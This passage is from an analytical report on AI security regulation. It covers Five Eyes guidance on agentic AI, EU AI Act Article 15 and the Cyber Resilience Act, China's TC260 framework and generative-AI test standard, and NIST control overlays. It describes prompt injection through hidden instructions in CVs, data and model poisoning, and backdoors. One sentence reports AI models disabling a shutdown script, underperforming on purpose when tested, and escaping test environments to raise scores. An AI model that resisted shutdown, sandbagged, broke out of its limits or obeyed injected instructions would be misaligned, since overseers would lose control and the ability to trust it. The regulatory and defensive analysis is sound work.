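The agencies continued to publish joint papers while the standards bodies worked. One from April 2024 covered deploying AI systems built by another organisation. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, mentions two from 2025. The May paper covered securing data throughout the life of an AI system, and the December paper AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations.

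On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a joint paper by agencies from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, describes it as a 30-page paper with more than 100 recommendations. The agencies group the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, according to passages quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

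This advice is more cautious than anything in EN 304 223. The shop's assistant would be a poor first project under it, because the assistant pays out money and handles customers' addresses. The shop could start with an assistant that only drafts replies, then add small refunds once staff had seen how it behaved.

The NCSC also published a short summary for organisations that want to use agents, less than five months after ETSI published EN 304 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists eight practices from the summary, such as minimal access, temporary credentials and planning for loss of control, and presents them as defined by EN 304 223. The standard requires operators to give a system only the permissions it needs. But it has no provision on temporary credentials, and none of its provisions mentions agents, so the NCSC had to supply that detail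 itself.

The NCSC issued more advice on agentic AI in August (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that the NCSC was responding to several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls. The agent might only suggest actions, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. The NCSC also warns against relying on the model's built-in safety features. This advice is explicitly interim, and formal guidance will replace it. In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices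 for Rogue AI Agents*).

Agencies can respond to events this quickly because they don't need a vote of national standards bodies. But a company now has to follow several overlapping documents, some of them temporary, and can't easily write them into a contract that will last for years. The company could sensibly use the standard for lasting duties such as inventories and incident plans, and the agencies' documents for current attacks.

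### Agreement among states

Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, and national standards bodies approved the European Standard. This broad support helps companies that sell in many countries, because they can expect similar questions from customers in each. It also makes it harder for a supplier to claim that no accepted practice exists for securing AI.

The documents agree largely because each was based on the one before, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the advice works than independent agreement would be. The NCSC led the guidelines with CISA, worked closely with DSIT on the code, and then drew on the resulting standard in its own advice on agents. General wording also makes agreement easier. Eighteen countries can all accept that restrictions should be "appropriate", but they might have taken years to agree on a maximum refund or a maximum success rate for attacks.

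None of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223 contains a numerical threshold. This is defensible for resistance to attacks, because a pass mark based on the attacks of 2024 would have been of little use to buyers a year later, but it is harder to defend for routine human work. ETSI could require operators to keep logs for six months and review unusual payments within one working day, and neither limit would become outdated when attackers changed their methods. A limit that suits a bank might be too expensive for a small shop, so ETSI would probably have to vary the limits according to how much damage a system can do.

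## Cybersecurity of AI in European Union law and agency guidance

Two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, require some security measures for AI. Both specify the results companies must achieve but leave most of the method to standards, and the standard on AI cybersecurity was still a draft in summer 2026. Companies therefore also rely on cybersecurity agencies' guidance, some of which predates both laws.

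### ENISA, BSI and ANSSI

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started with *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which covers the parts of an AI system that need protection and the threats to them. According to Digital Watch's *ENISA publishes report on AI cybersecurity challenges*, the report identified four needs: knowing what to secure, understanding how data is governed, managing threats across many organisations with shared taxonomies, and developing controls specific to AI.

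ENISA's 2021 study, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, addressed the last of these needs. According to *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, a page on the European Commission's Futurium website, the 2020 report stressed the danger of manipulated and poisoned data, and the 2021 study identified controls that organisations could use against such attacks.

ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) arranges good practice in three layers: general cybersecurity, AI-specific cybersecurity, and cybersecurity for AI in a particular sector. For a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the first layer covers servers and passwords, the second covers attacks on the model, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in a CV, and the third covers anything specific to recruitment. A company with sound general security can keep what it has and add the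 other two layers. *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)* (Polemi, 2023) stresses that the framework covers a system from conception to decommissioning and includes the whole supply chain.

In February 2025 France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, a risk analysis that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and other foreign agencies co-signed. The paper recommends that organisations match an AI system's autonomy to how critical its actions are, map its supply chain and track its connections to other systems.

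In August 2025 BSI and ANSSI published a paper applying "zero trust" to systems that use language models. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network, and the paper holds that the model itself should not be trusted by default either. It sets out six principles: authentication and authorisation, limits on inputs and outputs, sandboxing (running a component in isolation), monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and staff awareness.

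In the CV program, these principles would stop the model from opening other applicants' files or sending email while it reads a stranger's CV. They would do less to stop an applicant from getting a higher score with a hidden instruction, because the model has to score the CV and the program has to use that score. A person would have to read the CV to catch the manipulation.

In a June 2025 opinion, the ENISA Advisory Group (2025) asked ENISA to work on skills, among other things. It recommended training and exercises on AI-specific threats, an education roadmap, and advice that is easy to understand.

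### Article 15 and the attacks it names

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes recruitment, so the CV program is high-risk. The shop's assistant from earlier sections probably isn't, since answering customers' emails is not on the list.

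High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

| Named in Article 15 | Example with the CV program |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds false hiring records to the training data, and the program learns to favour one college. |
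| Model poisoning | The company builds on a free model that contains a backdoor. |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant hides text in a CV to get a higher score. |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider works out whether a particular person's CV was in the training data. |
| Model flaws | The model ranks very long CVs too highly, and applicants learn to exploit this. |

The first four are attacks that NIST's taxonomy also covers. The fifth is a weakness, and it would include almost any bad behaviour that an attacker could exploit. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but the third row covers it on a natural reading, because a hidden instruction in a CV, for example, is an input designed to make the model err.

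Jailbreaks are harder to classify because their writers are usually authorised users, not third parties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addresses one kind of misuse separately. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, which must account for foreseeable circumvention. Resistance to jailbreaks has therefore become a legal duty for this narrow class of content, whether or not the system is high-risk.

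### General-purpose models

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The main worry, unlike in Article 15, is theft. Someone who steals a copy of a model's parameters can remove its safeguards and use it anywhere, even if the original still works as intended.

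"Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 makes it slightly more specific by asking providers to state which attackers they intend to resist, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The Omnibus confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

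The duty in Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

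The Commission alone supervises these models. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office also supervises most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for most others. The AI Office would thus supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually supervise a product that another company builds on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance.

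### The Cyber Resilience Act and its reporting duty

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without AI. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* identifies three choices behind the law: covering all sectors, scaling duties to risk, and treating cybersecurity as product safety. Manufacturers must design products securely and keep handling vulnerabilities after the sale. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives December 2027 as the date when the full product rules take effect.

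One duty began earlier. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations which look after open-source software must do the same to the extent that they take part in developing a product. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page:

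| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | within a month |

The final deadline for vulnerabilities suits flaws that a patch can fix. If applicants are getting hidden instructions past the CV program, its maker may only be able to make the attack rarer, by adding a filter one month and retraining the model the next. The maker would then have to decide which of these partial measures starts the 14-day period.

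The reporting duty will also leave out many AI flaws that researchers know about. It would not have applied to EchoLeak, the leak in Microsoft's Copilot, because there was no evidence of real attacks. The CRA generally doesn't cover services that run entirely in the cloud and aren't part of a product, which is how many companies use AI. The reports should still be valuable for the attacks they cover, since most of the records described in earlier sections depend on what researchers and victims choose to disclose.

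Six days before the CRA's reporting duty began, the reporting platform had no public web address, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. It would also have no interface for automatic filing, so someone would have to complete each report by hand within the time limit. ENISA advised companies to wait if the platform was down. The platform opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). ComplexDiscovery also noted that, as the text is written, fines under the CRA apply only from 11 December 2027. If that reading is right, the duty applies for fifteen months before manufacturers can be fined under the CRA for failing to report.

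### How compliance with one law counts towards the other

The CV program falls under the CRA as software for sale and under the AI Act as a high-risk AI system. Under Article 12 of the CRA, its maker does not have to prove the same cybersecurity twice. In the text that Better Regulation reproduces, the program counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 if the product fulfils the CRA's essential security requirements, the maker's processes fulfil the CRA's requirements on handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. In that declaration, the manufacturer takes legal responsibility for its product.

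If the company protects the program against unauthorised access, ships it with secure default settings and has a process for issuing updates, it has done much of what the first two conditions require. To meet the third, it must also consider attacks on the model. Under the CRA's recitals (as published by Springlex, 2024), the risk assessment for a high-risk AI product should include risks to the AI system's cyber resilience. The company would therefore test the program with hidden instructions, check the origin of its training data, and record the results in the file supporting its declaration.

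Article 12 leaves accuracy and robustness to the AI Act. If the program misreads CVs with an unusual layout, and nobody was trying to fool it, the company still has to deal with the problem under Article 15.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argues that the CRA gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". This is largely right for ordinary security, which the CRA covers in much more detail. It's less convincing for attacks on the model, because the third condition refers back to the level of protection in Article 15 without defining that level. A company that follows the CRA knows that it must consider poisoning and evasion, but not how well its product must resist them.

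Taylor Wessing also explains that a product covered by both laws normally goes through the AI Act's conformity assessment, so that two sets of assessors don't check the same thing. For a recruitment tool, the company does that assessment itself. The exception is products that the CRA classes as important or critical, such as password managers. If the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess such a product itself, the CRA's own procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements, as the extract in Cyberday's *Article 12.1* sets out. According to the AI Act's recitals, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, this exception is meant to keep the use of the AI Act's procedure from reducing the level of assurance for critical products.

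Companies can be presumed to meet Article 15 in two other ways. They can follow a harmonised standard once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. Under *Article 42, EU AI Act*, they can also obtain a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme referenced in the Official Journal. The presumption then applies only to the requirements the certificate covers.

The Omnibus repeats the CRA's rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how it works. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) dates the new paragraph to 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the first high-risk systems have to meet Article 15.

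### The draft standard

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing prEN 18282, the standard intended to support Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It is separate from the ETSI standard developed from the UK code. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German catalogue entry, lists the draft's publication date as 15 May 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 15 July.

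CEN and CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a sequence of steps in which the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The chapter on measures follows Article 15 closely. It has a heading for each of the five problems the article names and, under each, headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it.

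CEN and CENELEC devote about eleven pages to the five problems and about one to threats to generative AI, a balance that seems dated for anyone building on a language model. They do, however, define direct and indirect prompt injection, which does not appear in any of the 72 provisions of ETSI's standard.

The draft's definition of data poisoning will be hard to translate into the terms of other frameworks. It gives "causative attack" as another name for data poisoning and includes the poisoning of data that a model retrieves while in use. Barreno and colleagues used "causative attack" only for attacks that change what a system learns. A false document in a search index changes only the model's input, so they would have called it exploratory, and NIST might class the same attack as indirect prompt injection.

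The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It would help the maker of the CV program deal with poisoned training data, but not with an administrator's stolen password. The CRA is strongest on conventional cybersecurity, so the two complement each other, roughly as the first two layers of ENISA's 2023 framework do.

### The timetable

Companies were originally due to meet the duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties.

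| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the CRA |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's full product rules |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

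Some older systems are also exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The maker of the CV program could release it in November 2027 and sell it for years without complying with Article 15. It would also have a reason to avoid redesigning the program to make it safer, since a significant change would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

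### What "appropriate" means

Suppose the CV program's maker tests it with 100 CVs that contain hidden instructions, and three of them reach the shortlist. A new style of attack then gets 40 through. Article 15 doesn't specify whether either result is appropriate.

CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but the draft's clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room to set thresholds for five kinds of attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft also lets a provider use another measure, provided it justifies the substitution in its documentation.

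The standardisers' reason is that AI-specific risks can't be eliminated, and that what is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and surroundings. They have a point, since three successful attacks in 100 might be tolerable if a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV, and unacceptable if the program sends out job offers by itself. But the company selling the CV program would choose the threshold, run the tests and approve the result. A national authority could disagree only after the program was in use. A standard could leave the threshold open and still require providers to publish their attack success rates and describe the attacks they tried, so that buyers could compare products.

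Where the law does call for outside assessors, its categories don't clearly fit new kinds of system. The Omnibus adds a list of codes for the types of AI that an assessor is competent to check, and it puts "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers. But most agents run on generative models, which have their own code, so an assessor of the shop's assistant could reasonably claim either code.

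### Duties that came before their standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and work on prEN 18282 began on 2 October 2024, 22 months before the original deadline, according to DIN's project page. Under that deadline, companies would have had to comply with Article 15 without the standard meant to explain it. The EU accepted this criticism in the Omnibus, which gives the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons for postponing the deadline.

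CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded by shortening their procedure for AI standards. If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the two bodies can publish it without a formal vote. The committee then leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it starts immediately. CEN and CENELEC call this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

The standard needs to be published quickly because companies need time to change their products after reading it. But the shortcut removes the usual chance to correct a draft before companies begin to rely on it. For example, the first edition could still have only one page on generative AI even if an expert pointed out in July that this was too little. The new legal deadlines are fixed, so companies will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standard is late again.

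### Double regulation

Companies also complain that several laws cover the same product. The EU maintains in the Omnibus that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, including attacks by third parties, and so complements product laws without duplicating them. It still made several concessions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where a product law already gives equivalent protection and limit the AI Act's requirements there. By 1 August 2027 it must publish guidelines on combining assessments under the AI Act and product laws. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that cover both. Machinery has moved almost entirely to its own regulation, which the Commission must update with matching requirements for AI.

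These changes help makers of regulated products such as lifts and toys. They do little for the CV program, because its overlap is with the CRA. Article 12 removes most of that overlap for design and testing, but a company must still file separate reports after an attack.

If an attacker exploited a flaw in the program to make it reject applicants from one ethnic group, the maker would have to send an early warning under the CRA within 24 hours. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk duties apply, the maker would therefore also have to report the attack under the AI Act, to a different authority.

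## China's AI security framework and generative AI standards

China's national standard for generative AI services sets many numerical requirements, such as how many questions to ask a model and what share of its answers may be unacceptable. Most of them concern whether a model produces content that the Chinese state prohibits, rather than whether it resists attack. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without quantifying it.

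### Who writes the documents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guides work on China's AI security framework and generative AI standards. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts them with state institutes, universities and companies. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is a general guide to AI risks and measures to address them.

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is narrower and much more precise. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China published it in April 2025 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November. It builds on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which already called for a security assessment of the hardware and software underlying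 a model. The new standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies therefore helped write the tests for their own products, which probably made the tests practical but may also have kept the pass marks low enough for them to meet.

### Three versions of the framework

| Version | Released | Main additions |
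|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | The first list of risks and measures |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Finer classes of risk, principles for grading risks, effects on jobs and ethics |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate classes for agents and robots, and a scheme for managing the risks of agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for more detailed rules.

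Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework kept the same structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting (MLex, *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls*, 2025). Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that version 1.0 concentrated on risks within the technology and risks in its use, while 2.0 paid more attention to wider effects on society (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information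 content.

The current edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has three classes of risk, each with a matching section of technical countermeasures:

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models, algorithms, data, and the computing facilities they run on | hallucination, injection attacks, data poisoning, flawed components |
| Application | What goes wrong when people or agents use AI | stolen agent credentials, injuries caused by robots, automated cyberattacks |
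| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment and ethics | AI escaping human control |

After the countermeasures, the framework sets out measures for governing AI and separate guidelines for model developers, application developers, operators and users. It also grades risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, so that stronger measures apply to greater risks.

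TC260 pairs risks with safeguards most clearly for agents. It lists four risks: abuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, misuse of tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. These largely overlap with OWASP's lists. In an appendix, TC260 recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, having a person approve dangerous operations, and revoking the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, compares this to the way a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. The appendix is nine pages long, while NIST's taxonomy has less than a page on agent security.

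Elsewhere, the classes are coarser than NIST's. A single entry on injection attacks covers adversarial examples, malicious instructions in the input, altered model weights and backdoors. The entry on poisoning includes tampering with documents that a trained model retrieves, as the draft European standard does, and also tampering with an agent's memory. Analysts who want to count backdoors or indirect prompt injections separately would need another scheme.

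TC260 also includes failures that no attacker causes, which NIST leaves out. Version 3.0 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. Under supply-chain security, it lists export controls by "individual countries" that cut off chips and software, a real threat to Chinese AI companies that their security engineers cannot fix.

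### Thirty-one classes of unacceptable content

The national standard applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. An appendix lists 31 classes of risk in training data and output.

| Group | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
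| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, breach of privacy, harm to mental health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine or finance |

The first 29 classes count as "illegal and unhealthy information" when a company checks its training data. The company must sample each source, such as a website, supplier or open dataset, before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content falls into these classes. It must then filter all the remaining data.

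The standard also regulates how companies obtain and combine training data. Companies need consent to train on personal information, records of where they got data they collected themselves, and contracts for data they bought. If they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard doesn't specify a ratio.

To test the finished model, a company needs a keyword library and three banks of questions:

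| Resource | Minimum size | Minimum per class | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each "core values" class, 100 for each kind of discrimination | weekly |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 classes, 20 for each of the other 14 | monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 classes | monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of the listed topics | monthly |

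The last question bank covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. A company therefore can't pass the test by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

The class minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords and 1,130 of the 2,000 general questions, so the company can spread the rest as it likes.

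### Working through a test

The main checks have these pass marks:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | at least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
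| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a company is about to launch a text chatbot and its question banks are the minimum size. Its testers draw 1,000 general questions at random and find 80 unacceptable answers. The software check finds 60 unacceptable answers in its own sample.

acceptable answers, read by people = (1,000 − 80) ÷ 1,000 = 92 per cent

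acceptable answers, checked by software = (1,000 − 60) ÷ 1,000 = 94 per cent

Both results pass. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96 per cent), which passes too. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6 per cent). The limit is 15, so it fails the whole output check. The company has to make the chatbot refuse fewer harmless questions, then test again in case it now also answers more of the questions it should refuse.

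If the second attempt brings the 18 refusals down to 12 and changes nothing else, the chatbot passes. But the pass marks apply only to the total, so a chatbot could pass both tests while answering every question in one class badly, such as those on terrorism and extremism. If the company has the minimum of 50 general questions on that class, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and all 25 could be among the 80 bad answers. The refusal sample would contain about 12 questions on it, and these could be the 12 that the chatbot failed to refuse. A minimum score for each class would solve this, although the company would need more questions per class to measure it reliably.

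The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and ordinary users mostly ask about other things, so a pass mark of 90 per cent, which allows one bad answer in ten, is less lenient for a public service than it looks. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, so the figure describes the model without the filters that a company might add.

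The score also depends on how hard the questions are. The appendix sets how many questions each class needs but doesn't require any to be jailbreaks. As in the American hijacking test, rewording an attack can make it far more successful, and a bank of plainly worded questions could fail to show this.

### Attacks on the model

The standard includes security engineering requirements. A company must audit its development software for vulnerabilities, check the model regularly for backdoors, and monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. It must also keep its training systems separate from the systems that serve users.

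None of these duties sets a minimum level of performance. For backdoor checks, for example, an assessor looks for a technical plan and records of the checks, but no one has to plant a backdoor to test whether the company finds it. For injection attacks, the assessor looks for a detection method and a log. A company whose filter misses most injections could therefore comply, much as it could under ETSI's standard.

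The numerical checks on training data are poor protection against poisoning. A dataset can pass the manual check with 4 per cent of its content unacceptable, but poisoning 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the spam filter SpamBayes unusable. More importantly, the poisoned messages consisted of ordinary words, so a search for prohibited content would not have flagged them.

### Filing

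The standard is formally voluntary. A catalogue entry under its other English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists it as "recommended". But companies that offer public services capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people need to file those services with the authorities. The standard is mainly for these services and, according to its introduction, supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation.

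This gives the authorities a ready-made set of questions, and a company that ignored the standard would have to show in some other way that its service was acceptable. But the text does not commit the authorities to accept a service that passes or reject one that fails. The sampling sizes and question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are in the main requirements.

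Wen similarly says that the governance framework isn't compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies and that following it can win customers' trust.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The drafters used "security" in their English title for the standard, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, mostly used "safety" in its translation. CSET reasoned that the drafters deal mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

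The word also covers state security. In an article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI. The first was to political security, with examples such as deepfakes that spread rumours, and the second was cyberattacks. With this broad meaning, one standard can naturally cover subversive statements, consent for personal data, and backdoors.

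This approach lets a company prepare one assessment for several concerns, using the same question banks to test for political content, discrimination and privacy. The tests are also specific enough for two assessors to compare results, which isn't possible under ETSI's standard or Article 15 of the AI Act. Regulators elsewhere could borrow the method, including its useful check on excessive refusals, and substitute their own classes of content.

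A company's security result depends partly on political obedience. "Harming the national image" is on the same list as breach of privacy, and a truthful answer about an official scandal might count as a failure. Because all 31 classes feed into one percentage, a customer can't tell whether a model that scored 93 per cent lost the other 7 per cent for forbidden opinions or leaked personal details. The mixture also affects what companies work on. The standard requires new keywords every week and new questions every month, but sets no such timetable for trying new attacks.

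Commentators disagree on how much China's approach differs from that of other countries. An expert named Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 brought the framework closer to international norms such as trustworthy AI. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The Korean outlet OhmyNews sees a deeper difference. It argues that the United States worries about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society. Tse is probably right about attacks on models, since TC260's entries on agents resemble OWASP's. OhmyNews is more convincing on content, where the Chinese documents include categories that the other frameworks lack.

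### Evidence from practice

CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A company that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat its assessment after each important change.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says the system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. He doesn't say how many services regulators have checked or how many failed, so his account can't settle CSET's doubt.

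Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre is more critical in the same report, saying that regular professional testing is still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's guardrails. His centre helped draft version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The three gaps correspond closely to the areas where the standard either requires records or assesses only content.

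China is moving towards firmer rules for agents. A May 2026 policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India reports that work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

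## Control catalogues and company frameworks

China wrote a new standard for generative AI, with its own tests. In the United States, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already must use. Companies and industry bodies have also published catalogues and frameworks, often on problems that their own products address.

### From attacks to controls

A list of attacks is organised by what an attacker does and a control catalogue by what a defender does, and their entries don't match one to one. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides, lists 11 existing controls for model poisoning, followed by an ellipsis. They include restricting access, keeping a record of the approved configuration, checking files for changes and vetting suppliers. Restricting access also limits the damage from prompt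 injection, stolen passwords and dishonest employees. A company therefore has to judge how much each control contributes against each attack. The advantage of a catalogue is that an auditor can check whether a control is in place much more easily than whether a company is "protected against poisoning".

SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, which add to a basic control. Since no system needs all of them, NIST publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

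An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. Its writers can add, remove or reword controls, set values that the catalogue leaves open, and explain how controls apply. NIST has earlier overlays for industrial control systems and email.

Pillitteri and Vassilev argue that AI needs largely the same controls as any other software, and that many organisations already know how to apply and assess them. They also complain that guidance on AI security is often too general to assess consistently. Their argument for existing controls is strong for theft of a model or tampering with its files. It looks weaker for prompt injection, because no control in the catalogue can make a language model separate instructions from data. However, there is some evidence that existing controls can contain the damage.

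### NIST's overlays for AI

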